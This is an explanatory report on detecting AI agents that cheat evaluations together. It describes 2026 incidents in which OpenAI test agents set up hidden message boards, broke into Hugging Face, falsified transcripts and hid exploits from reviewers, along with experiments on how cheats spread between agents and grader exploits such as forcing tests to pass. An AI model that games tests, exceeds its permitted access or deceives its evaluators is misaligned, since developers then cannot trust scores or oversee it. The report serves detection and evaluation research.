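# Detecting coordinated evaluation gaming by multiple AI agents

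## What coordinated evaluation gaming is and what evaluators can observe

Coordinated evaluation gaming happens when several AI agents under test share information or divide work to get passing grades without doing their tasks as intended. An AI agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through a task in many steps. Single agents had cheated on tests for some time before agents began cheating together in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI test agents, which the company had meant to isolate, were trading cheats on a message board that one of them had set up.

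An evaluator who finds the same cheat in the work of fifty agents has to ask whether those agents were in contact. Often they were not, and the evidence that would show whether they were is less complete than one might expect.

### How an agent evaluation works

The evaluator is the person or organisation that sets the test and interprets its results. The test consists of tasks, each with a written instruction, such as to fix a bug that a user has reported, and a criterion for success. The agent works in an environment, usually a sealed-off virtual computer holding the files and programs it needs. A scaffold is the software that carries out the model's commands in this environment and returns the results to the model.

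*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work on a task as a loop. The model reasons, takes an action such as running a program, reads the result, and repeats until it decides to stop or runs out of budget. A grader, either a program or another model, then decides whether what the model hands in passes. The score is usually the share of tasks passed.

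A model's output varies between attempts, so evaluators have it attempt each task several times. A run is one agent's attempt at one or more tasks in its own environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial" for much the same thing. Large evaluations consist of thousands of runs, many of which happen at the same time on the same company's machines.

### Exploits and reward hacking

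An exploit is a way to get a passing grade without doing the task as intended. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the n-th prime number, and the grader tests it only on the 5th, 10th and 100th. An agent can pass every test with a function that hard-codes those three answers (11, 29 and 541) and returns nonsense for every other input.

Other exploits target the grading software itself. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one against SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software. The program that runs the tests automatically loads a certain configuration file if it finds one in the project folder. An agent can include in its submission a nine-line configuration file that changes every test's reported outcome to a pass. Wang and colleagues also built an automated auditor and ran it on ten popular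 benchmarks. It produced working exploits for all ten and reached near-perfect scores on nine without solving a single task.

Reward hacking means earning a high score through an exploit. According to NIST's *Background* on the subject, the term comes from reinforcement learning, where a model in training receives a numerical reward for success and may learn to get it in a way the developer never intended. Tests normally give no reward, but METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) still uses the term because METR, a nonprofit evaluator, takes cheating on its tests as evidence of what the model learned in training.

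For measurement, it does not matter whether the agent understood that it was breaking a rule. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator has implemented it. They distinguish two kinds of exploit: solution contamination, where the agent looks up the answer, and grader gaming, where it fools the scoring system.

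The frequency of cheating varies widely. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, reports exploit attempts in 38 of 2,912 runs, or 1.3%. METR found reward hacking by o3, an OpenAI model, in 0.7% of runs across one suite of tasks and in every run on one task from another suite.

### Why one exploit turns up in many runs

Some loopholes are so easy to find that many agents find them independently. In CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, an agent has to attack a server through one specified software flaw, but the grader checks only the effect, such as whether the server has stopped responding. One model flooded its server with random data. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic bypassed the intended flaw, and several did so on the same few tasks, which could happen without any contact between them.

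The instructions can also push every run toward the same behavior. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems containing a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. In teams whose shared record was still empty, 133 of 408 agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced much of this cheating to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When he removed that sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated.

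Training is another common cause, since copies of one model bring the same learned behaviour to every run. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, exposed four small open models to documents about three exploits and then trained them on coding problems with a grader that all three exploits could fool. The exploits were ending the test program early with a success code, returning an object that compares as equal to anything, and adding a configuration file like the one described above. Two of the models, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, came to favour the early exit, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B favoured the configuration file. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports that one exploit tends to displace the others within a training run, though its evidence comes from a small model that the researchers had seeded with the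 exploits. If larger models behave similarly, many copies of one model could use the same exploit without communicating.

Sometimes, however, a run finds traces of an earlier one and copies from them. Anthropic noticed its model Claude gaining an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the git history (the log of changes to a project's files) from previous runs. Those earlier runs had not addressed the traces to anyone. Seeing such a record can make an agent much more likely to cheat. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

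Coordination goes further and means that runs share information or divide work in order to pass an evaluation by using an exploit, as the agents on the 2026 message board did. "Contact" here means that information travels between runs, whether one run finds what another left behind or the two exchange messages.

Contact between agents is sometimes permitted. Many systems consist of agents that work in teams, and Vaid's agents read their teammates' code through a file the experiment supplied for that purpose. A cheat that spreads through such a file is still reward hacking, even though the sharing is allowed. An unsanctioned channel is any shared place through which runs communicate when the evaluator meant to isolate them. The same folder could be a permitted channel or an unsanctioned one, depending on the evaluator's design. An evaluator who has not written down beforehand what runs may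 share will have a hard time saying afterwards which contact broke the rules.

### What follows for scores and remedies

A pass obtained through an exploit is a bad measurement whatever the exploit's origin, and evaluators generally discard it. Communication between runs causes a further problem because it makes their results depend on one another. If 40 of 100 isolated runs cheat, 40% is a reasonable estimate of how often that model cheats on that task. This holds even if the cheating comes from a habit learned in training, since the habit belongs to the model under test. But if one run found the exploit and 39 others read about it, the same 40% is a poor estimate of how often the model would cheat by itself. If the test were repeated and no run happened to find the exploit early, there might be almost no cheating.

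Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in clumps, the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work of 1965:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of observations in a clump, and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for no more alike than observations from different clumps to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If 200 runs come in clumps of 20 and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 10.5. The 200 runs then carry about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the margin of error is a little over three times as wide as it would be if all the runs were independent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to test prompts written from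 the same templates, and cautions that using an effective sample size in further calculations is only a rough approximation. Applying the formula to runs that share exploits is a proposal, and the evaluator would first have to find out which runs belong together. This is easy when agents are permitted to work as a team, because each team is a clump.

The remedy also depends on the cause. If agents keep finding a loophole independently, the evaluator should repair the task or the grader. Repair is less effective if the agents learned to cheat in training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes models that learned to override the checking code in one training environment and then, on a different benchmark, wrote the expected answers to the visible tests into their programs. Closing one loophole would not have removed their disposition to cheat, so the developer has to change the training. If the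 cause is traces left over from earlier runs, the evaluator should give each run a clean environment. If the agents coordinated, the evaluator has to close the channel they used and then re-examine every run that could have reached it, including those that look honest.

### The evidence an evaluator holds

Scores are the easiest evidence to collect, but also the weakest. METR found some of its cases by looking for implausibly high scores, but this doesn't work on pass/fail tasks, where a cheat and an honest solution get the same score. A pass is more informative on an impossible task, one that an agent cannot pass by the intended route, because it indicates an exploit. Even then, the score doesn't show where the exploit came from. A sudden rise in passes halfway through a batch could come from a cheat spreading or from a change in the environment.

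Submissions can reveal which exploit a run used, but suspicious code may never execute, or may sit beside a correct solution that would have passed anyway. Hu and colleagues therefore counted a cheat only if the submission also failed a second, stricter grader. A shared loophole is weak evidence that agents were in contact. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of finding security flaws in mobile apps, when two separate attempts by an agent both succeeded, they exploited the same weakness in 42 of 44 cases, although the attack code varied a good deal. The study concerns legitimate attacks, not cheating, but it shows how readily unconnected runs converge. Differently worded code does not rule out contact either. In one of Vaid's experiments, every agent that cheated wrote original code, including agents that had been looking at a teammate's cheat.

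A transcript records an agent's reasoning, tool calls and outputs during a run. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a successful bug fix, which might reflect understanding or might be a patch copied from the project's history. Both pass, and only the transcript shows which one happened. A transcript can contain direct evidence of contact between runs, such as a command that opened another run's file, or only hints. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends reading successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut. An agent that had just been given a cheat would probably finish quickly, but so would one with a well-practised habit.

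A transcript that shows no cheating is weak evidence that none occurred. In Hu and colleagues' study, the two Qwen models hid the exploit or presented it as legitimate in their written reasoning in about 30% of the cases where they cheated, and Gemma and Llama did so in nearly all of theirs. CAISI warns that its transcript search may have missed cases. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

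Infrastructure logs record which files and servers a run reached, and when. They are the best evidence of a route by which information could travel between runs. If a log shows that one run stored a file and another fetched it ten minutes later, the evaluator knows that information could have passed from the first run to the second. The log does not establish that the second agent read the file or acted on it, and where all runs use the same server for ordinary purposes, innocent traffic will look much the same. An evaluator can exclude contact only over the routes that were recorded, and even in the 2026 investigation, Wijk and colleagues had to work with reconstructed timestamps.

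### Null model, false positives and power

When there is no direct trace of contact between agents, the evaluator has to decide how much similarity in their behavior is too much. Examiners face the same problem when they suspect copying. For example, two students might take a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, both get the same 20 questions wrong, and choose the same wrong option on 15 of them. The examiner then has to judge whether one copied from the other.

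The answer depends on how often honest students would match. A null model is a statistical description of this. For agents, it describes how similar their runs would be if the agents had not been in contact. The simplest null model for the exam has each student picking at random among the three wrong options. Two honest students would then match on about seven of the 20 questions, and about one pair in 6,000 would match on 15 or more.

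If the examiner flags every pair with 15 or more matches, the false positive rate, or the share of innocent pairs flagged, is that one in 6,000. A group of 1,000 students forms 499,500 pairs. Even at this low rate, the examiner would flag about 84 innocent pairs if every pair had 20 such questions.

Statistical power is the chance that the test flags a pair who shared answers. Suppose a student copies each answer with probability one half and otherwise picks at random. The 15-match rule catches this student only about 30% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 12 raises the power to about 81%, but it also raises the false positive rate to 1.3%, or roughly one innocent pair in 77. With the number of questions fixed, a threshold that misses fewer cheats also flags more innocent pairs.

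All of these figures assume random picking, and that assumption is the most likely source of error in the calculation. Two students who learned from the same faulty textbook will make the same mistakes. If honest students match on 60% of their shared errors, about one innocent pair in eight will have 15 or more matches in 20, so that many matches would not prove copying.

Language models' errors are much closer to the textbook case than to random guessing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both missed a four-option question. Agreement was substantially higher than the one third expected by chance, and it reached 97% for two related Llama models. For that pair, 15 matches in 20 would be surprisingly few. An evaluator comparing copies of a single model therefore needs an isolated baseline, which shows how similar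 the copies are when they run the same tasks with no possible contact.

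## How isolated test agents came to share cheats in 2026

A baseline of isolated runs is only useful if the runs really are isolated. Twice in the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI ran large groups of agents that it meant to keep apart but that left messages for one another. One group left them on a server inside OpenAI's network, and the other on a little-used German website. In both cases, someone noticed part of what was happening weeks before the agents stopped.

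### The first message board, May to early July

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, the sealed-off virtual computers described above. Some tasks require software that the sandbox doesn't contain, according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident. The company let agents download it from a package repository, a server that stores copies of software packages, so that they would not need the open internet. The repository ran on Artifactory, a commercial product. Many agents logged in with the same credentials, which also let them store files there. The agents couldn't access each other's computers, but they could all read and write files on this server.

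The earliest file that OpenAI has found there dates from 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet from documents on Google Drive, which it could not access. While trying to reach them through Artifactory, it happened to leave a file on the server. Four days later, another agent in training needed a protein database file that it could not access. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By 13 May, other agents had found such notes and were writing their own.

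OpenAI had not intended either task to be impossible. At this point the agents were mostly asking for missing materials, as a person with a broken assignment might. By 26 May, some had used information from the board to get onto the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board. This was more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the board stayed in use.

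The next warning came during ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent has to write code that exploits a known flaw in a program to obtain a secret string, the "flag". On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A day later, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a computer tries many network connections to see which services answer. The staff on call traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also saw that its agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and a way into the rest of the network, but advised that there was no need to stop the run.

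The responders had found the channel and understood its purpose, so better detection would not have helped. OpenAI doesn't explain the responders' decision. A port sweep is normal in a test of hacking skill, so the episode may have looked like the test working as intended. According to OpenAI, in the first week of July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board, or what the communication between agents meant.

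By then the agents' heavy traffic had brought the server down. Artifactory stopped working late on 4 July, and an alert followed on 5 July. Responders found an administrator-level break-in, including an account and software that the agents had added. They took the server offline and brought up a fresh one the next day, which erased the board. They also withdrew the shared credentials from new runs and blocked the method the agents had used to become administrators. But agents in many sandboxes could still reach a common server when OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

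### The second board and the attack on Hugging Face

The new experiments used tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues, who studied this phase on OpenAI's premises, estimate that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was running with some safeguards off. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Part of that training took place while the first board was in use, so wiping the server deleted the messages but not anything the model had learned from exchanging them.

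On 8 July agents began leaving messages in the names of folders on the rebuilt server. The board that most of them ended up using started late that evening, when an agent that had noticed others using the server posted a request for ideas. Its task was impossible because the program it was supposed to attack threw away the output of the flawed code, which meant the flaw could never reveal the flag. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

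If "tens of thousands" of runs means at least 20,000, the 1,200 that took part in the board were at most 6% of them. A reviewer who read 20 transcripts picked at random would then have had at least a 29% chance of seeing none of those 1,200.

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same impossible task found the board. It had a much larger budget, so the first agent handed over its notes. The second agent complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and began giving out work. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues traced the assignments of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work from the second agent, directly or through other agents.

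Even so, the agents were loosely organised. They announced holds and vetoes to avoid spoiling each other's work, and many agents respected them, but one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. Agents other than the original coordinator led the attack that followed.

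Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets on its website, and the agents thought it might hold material about their benchmark. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and it posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return data it should have kept private. After a second agent reproduced this and posted it, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues report that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew took part, and they count about 700 participants overall. Over three days the agents ran their own code on 41 of the worker programs that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

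The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for agents that considered telling a human about any of this and found between three and six, none of which did so.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack and announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Most of the agents on the board had stopped by then. Many, including the leading coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an external process killed them, but found no sign that anyone had stopped them because of the attack.

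OpenAI's alert on 19 July was about a separate problem, a group of agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, but it led responders back to ExploitGym. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its own investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's server, and these matches identified the attacker. The same day, OpenAI disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. It made the incident public on 21 July.

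OpenAI now says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents discussed what they were doing so openly. But OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the incident, when it already knew what to look for, and its staff had seen the first board on 27 June without the expanded monitoring.

### A grader the agents had partly imagined

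Soon after the second board appeared, one agent suggested that the benchmark generated its flags from public information. Another agent extracted a real flag and confirmed this. Within hours, any agent on the board could work out the correct flag for every task, which would have earned it full marks.

Most agents did not use it. Their instructions said that only the intended flaw would count, and they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym. They concluded that a model would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in another way. Wijk and colleagues learned that OpenAI was not running this check, so an agent that submitted the calculated flag would have passed.

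The agents therefore spent most of their effort on deceiving a reviewer that did not exist. Some developed ways to falsify their transcripts. Others built easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack and tried to make the server deliver these instead of the originals, but failed. Agents also tried to find out how the grader worked. They would normally learn nothing about this because they shut down once they submit, so some left behind small scripts that would send a message to the board when the grader started up.

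Experiments like these could ruin the run of the agent that carried them out, so agents acting as recruiters pressed others to volunteer if they had little budget left, or if they had already seen a calculated flag and expected to fail anyway. One agent got permission to take down its own target program on condition that it accepted "permadeath", meaning it could not recover, and it went ahead.

This behavior is hard to detect from scores. Some of the agents that helped the group most would have failed their own tasks, so a search for runs that gained from sharing would miss them. Others had a passing answer but did not submit it. The pass rate may have looked normal while a thousand agents were cooperating, but this is hard to confirm because many of them stopped before they could submit anything.

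OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree somewhat about what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI says they "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues think clues about the grader mattered more. They had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. The model labeled 97 agents as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When it had to choose one main motive per agent, it chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. The two motives also overlap, because another agent's record could both contain a solution and show how the grader had treated it.

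OpenAI set the limits of that investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July. The three investigators spent six days on site. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, as saying that groups such as METR depend on the company's goodwill for access. Wijk and colleagues did have over a thousand unredacted transcripts and most of the board's messages, so their account of July rests on a good deal of evidence. OpenAI's account is the only source for what happened in May and during training generally.

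### Which runs took part

OpenAI reviewed its past ExploitGym results and found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks on the board, compared with the roughly 22% expected if agents had discussed tasks regardless of difficulty. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700).

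This is the strongest statistical trace in either incident, and it gives evaluators a good idea of where to look. It would not have revealed the board, because evaluators have to read the messages to calculate it. Agents stuck on unsolvable tasks would also try to cheat on those tasks more than on others if they had no contact. An evaluator should therefore expect suspicious runs to be concentrated on unsolvable tasks whether or not the agents are communicating.

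Unsolved tasks are also not quite the same as impossible ones. Wijk and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators estimated that roughly 30–40% of targets were impossible. Applied to all 898 tasks, that would be between 269 and 359, or about 70 to 160 more than OpenAI's 198 unsolved tasks. The creators may have overestimated, or "impossible" may mean impossible through the intended flaw. OpenAI's grader did not check which flaw an agent had used, so a task would have counted as solved even if a model captured the flag through a different one. If that happened, some of the 700 solved tasks were impossible tasks that a model passed by exploiting another flaw.

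Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to probe their sandboxes and end up on the board. OpenAI varied these budgets, setting some far above what its customers can buy, because it wanted to measure the most that the models could do. Exposure may explain part of the effect, since an agent that runs for days has more time to come across other agents' messages than one that finishes in an hour. Contact is most likely in tests that push a model to its limit, so a short trial run with small budgets could easily show none.

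Unauthorised communication between agents had been getting more serious before the July tests. OpenAI searched the recorded reasoning from one of the training runs that produced the research model and found a sharp rise in the more serious kind, such as passing on data that the agents were not supposed to share. The overall rate stayed roughly flat, so tracking only the total would have missed this rise.

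OpenAI believes the behavior grew out of legitimate teamwork. It trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, in exercises that reward cooperation. In other exercises without the tool, agents sometimes left notes in shared places as a memory aid or to test a system. Later agents found the notes, inferred that other agents were present and started to collaborate, and the training then reinforced this. The explanation fits the sequence of events in May, but OpenAI does not describe training a model without the collaboration tool to see whether the behavior still appeared.

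### Pooled answers on a German wiki

After the Hugging Face attack, researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen searched the public internet for other traces of AI agents. They published their findings on 4 September 2026 as *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (summary quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 472*). The agents had a web-lookup task, for which OpenAI meant to let them view web pages but not post anything. They worked out how to post through their reading access and left about 18,000 messages on an obscure German wiki, where they asked for answers, pooled their results and shared ways around their restrictions.

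The messages suggest that the tasks had a time limit, which would explain the interest in pooling answers. An agent that was running out of time could take an answer another had already looked up. This is much closer to copying in an exam than anything on the Artifactory board, where the agents mainly shared tools and research. The researchers describe a lookup task, although Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) supposed that the agents were taking a hacking test, presumably because some posts discussed attacks on the wiki itself.

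Willison (2026) gives a timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Agents made test edits on another wiki on 11 May, one day before the first note on Artifactory. On 24 May they began posting lists of links on DseWiki, a dormant site for German-speaking programmers. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June the agents worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they began saving copies under titles that started with ZZZ. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst on a different topic on 1 and 2 July.

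The moderator was therefore the first person known to have noticed, but could hardly have known that the spam came from a test at an AI company. OpenAI may have found out later in June. According to Nolan, visitors whom the researchers linked to OpenAI came to the site shortly before the edits stopped, and the researchers concluded that employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. If they are right, somebody at OpenAI stopped one group of agents from sharing answers on about 22 June, five days before the on-call staff let another group carry on.

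OpenAI has confirmed that the agents were its own. Before that, the evidence was circumstantial. Roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to the company, but anyone could have chosen such a name. The number of agents is less certain because they named themselves. Ars Technica reports 3,700 different names over six weeks, but one agent could have used several names, or several agents could have used the same one. The public edits also don't show which runs read an answer and then submitted it, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the sharing raised the scores.

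To find the wiki, the researchers asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, what kinds of website an agent with read-only web access might still be able to write on. They then searched the categories it listed, which included old wikis. This method doesn't require access to a company's logs, but it can only find messages that agents left in public and that nobody has deleted.

It is still unclear how so many agents found the same obscure site. Willison suggests that the agents were in training and that the training rewarded those that used the wiki, so later agents already knew where to go. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If it is true, agents could end up at the same site without any of them telling another about it, and an evaluator who searched the transcripts for such a message would not find one.

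OpenAI responded the day after publication, in a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints in full. The company said it had considered the "wiki incident" an instance of misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) similar to others it had already made public. It added that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such incidents and promised its own framework within weeks. Reuters had reported that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks, and that some people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. Nolan writes that the European Commission confirmed it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when.

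Volunteers began finding similar messages on other websites within hours of the researchers' publication, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). OpenAI had said in its statement that its agents wrote to "several internet sites", but had not named them.

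## How a cheat passes from one agent to another

Nobody ran OpenAI's agents a second time without the message boards, so the incidents cannot show how many of them would have cheated anyway. Controlled experiments can measure this because the researcher decides which agents see a cheat. Several appeared in the autumn of 2026. Their results all show that one visible cheat can be enough to change what other agents do, but they differ sharply on which models copy it.

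### What one visible cheat does

Vaid ran the largest set, 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents (counting an agent once for each round it worked). Every experiment used the kind of problem described earlier, in which correct code fails a faulty test. The instructions forbade altering the tests or writing code for particular test inputs (special-casing), and told the agent to write "ABORT" and explain if it could not do the task as specified.

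In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. A program labelled each entry based only on the visible tests, so it marked cheats "accepted" and honest code "rejected".

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which broke the rule 7% of the time when it worked alone. The earlier figures, 94% cheating after seeing an accepted cheat and 4% after seeing only honest work, seem to come from teams whose records filled up with live teammates' work. If so, the gap between them overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. A problem that makes one agent more likely to cheat will do the same to its teammates, so some of the agents that saw a cheat would have cheated anyway.

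Later experiments avoid this difficulty because Vaid wrote the record himself and varied one thing at a time. In one of them he changed only the number of accepted cheats, with 78 agents in each condition:

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The first cheat causes most of the harm. Luna's high starting rate of cheating, 44%, probably comes from the sentence about acceptance in the instructions. In another experiment, that sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat, which is also 44%.

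A visible cheat could spread by showing agents a method or by suggesting that the rule doesn't matter, and the evidence supports both explanations. In Experiment 1, Vaid showed single agents a working cheat as an anonymous snippet, and the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Attributing the snippet to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no difference. But when he later gave teams an identical cheat under different labels, the odds of cheating were about 22 times as high with "accepted" as with the alternatives (a rejection, a reversed acceptance or no label). Adding one line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%.

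Two in three agents still cheated after the audit. Vaid also put an AI reviewer in charge of the labels, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat, so catching a cheat does little good if other agents can still read the code.

The snippet tripled the rate of cheating in Experiment 1, but the cheaters all wrote original code, so an evaluator searching the submissions for text copied from the snippet would have found nothing. Vaid reports this lack of copying for Experiment 1 only. It isn't surprising for this kind of exploit, since an agent needs only the idea to write the line or two of code that special-cases one input.

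Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. When the record carried no labels, a team chat message naming the faulty test and the rule cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. In a separate experiment with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning. In *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a brief warning made agents almost completely immune to self-spreading ideas, but that warning was in the agents' instructions from the start, and no grader's approval contradicted it.

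Seeing a cheat in the record for one problem can also make an agent more likely to cheat on the next. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record both times. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. An evaluator who sets several tasks in one conversation may therefore find cheating even on tasks whose records contained no cheat.

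### Spread through a network

Vaid then tested whether a cheat spreads beyond the agents that see the original. He built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw only the latest code of its six neighbours, without labels. Each network had one planted agent that cheated in every round, 64 planted agents that submitted correct code, and 191 live agents. On the first of two problems, 11% of live agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, the 30% dropped to 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

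Most of the first 11% cannot have copied the cheat from the planted agent, even though this looks like contagion. Only six agents in each network, about 3% of the live ones, could see its code. Another of Vaid's experiments suggests that the others began cheating after watching teammates fail, which can start the same exploit in several places at once. Agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test cheated 14% of the time, with no cheat visible to them, while agents with an empty record almost never did.

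The task also matters. In the networks that worked on the second problem, all 3,055 submissions by live agents followed the rule, although a planted agent was cheating where its neighbours could see it. The shape of the network may matter less. Cheating reached 34% where Vaid had shuffled the links at random and 26% where an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other, but the experiment had little power to detect such a difference.

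### Cheats that travel through code, memory and plans

Hu and colleagues studied a harder kind of transmission, in which the agent sees cheats only on tasks other than its own. They took submissions from two of the small models they had trained to cheat, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which used a configuration file, and Gemma-3-12B, which used an early exit. They then tested fourteen models without this training. Each read 3, 5 or 10 passing submissions from one of the two cheating models, presented as the team's library of past solutions, and then solved a new problem.

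The table shows how often some of the targets cheated when the source was Qwen. "Code" and "retries" are for ten example submissions.

| Target | Code | Retries after failure | Shared memory | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% | 11.1% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% | 0.0% | not tested |
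| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 8.7% | 16.0% | 24.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 40.9% |

The columns measure different things, so figures are best compared within a column. "Code" and "shared memory" give the share of the target's submissions that were cheats. "Retries" covers only the problems where the target's first attempt failed and the grader returned the error and allowed another attempt. "Plans" gives the share of problems on which the target cheated at least once while a source agent wrote plans for it and revised them along the way.

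Models differ greatly in how often they pick up an exploit, and a low rate has more than one explanation. Llama-3.3-70B almost never picked up the exploit from code but used it on 41% of problems when a plan told it what to do, so it may not have recognised the trick in the examples. GPT-5.5 seemed immune on first attempts but then cheated on a quarter of the problems it had failed, which an evaluator who kept only first submissions would have missed.

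The source models' training caused the cheating. When Hu and colleagues used source models with only half of that training, no target cheated more than about 2% of the time. With an untrained planner, the highest cheating rate was 1%.

The form of the exploit also affected how often the target cheated. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions after seeing ten of Qwen's, which used a configuration file, but in only 19% after seeing ten of Gemma's, which used a bare command to exit. Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration file looks like reusable test equipment, whereas the exit command has no obvious connection with solving the problem. The same file works on any task, so a target can copy it unchanged. A search for shared text is therefore more likely to find this exploit than those in Vaid's experiments, which are tied to one input of one problem.

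### When a cheat grows and when it dies out

In the experiments above, the target could always learn directly from the original source. Hu and colleagues also built chains of six agents in which only the first saw the source's work, and each later agent saw passing submissions from the one before it. On the full set of problems, the cheats generally faded as honest solutions diluted them. On hard problems, which the target could solve in at most half of its attempts, the cheats often persisted, and in the chains that began with Gemma's early exit, Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more as the chain went on.

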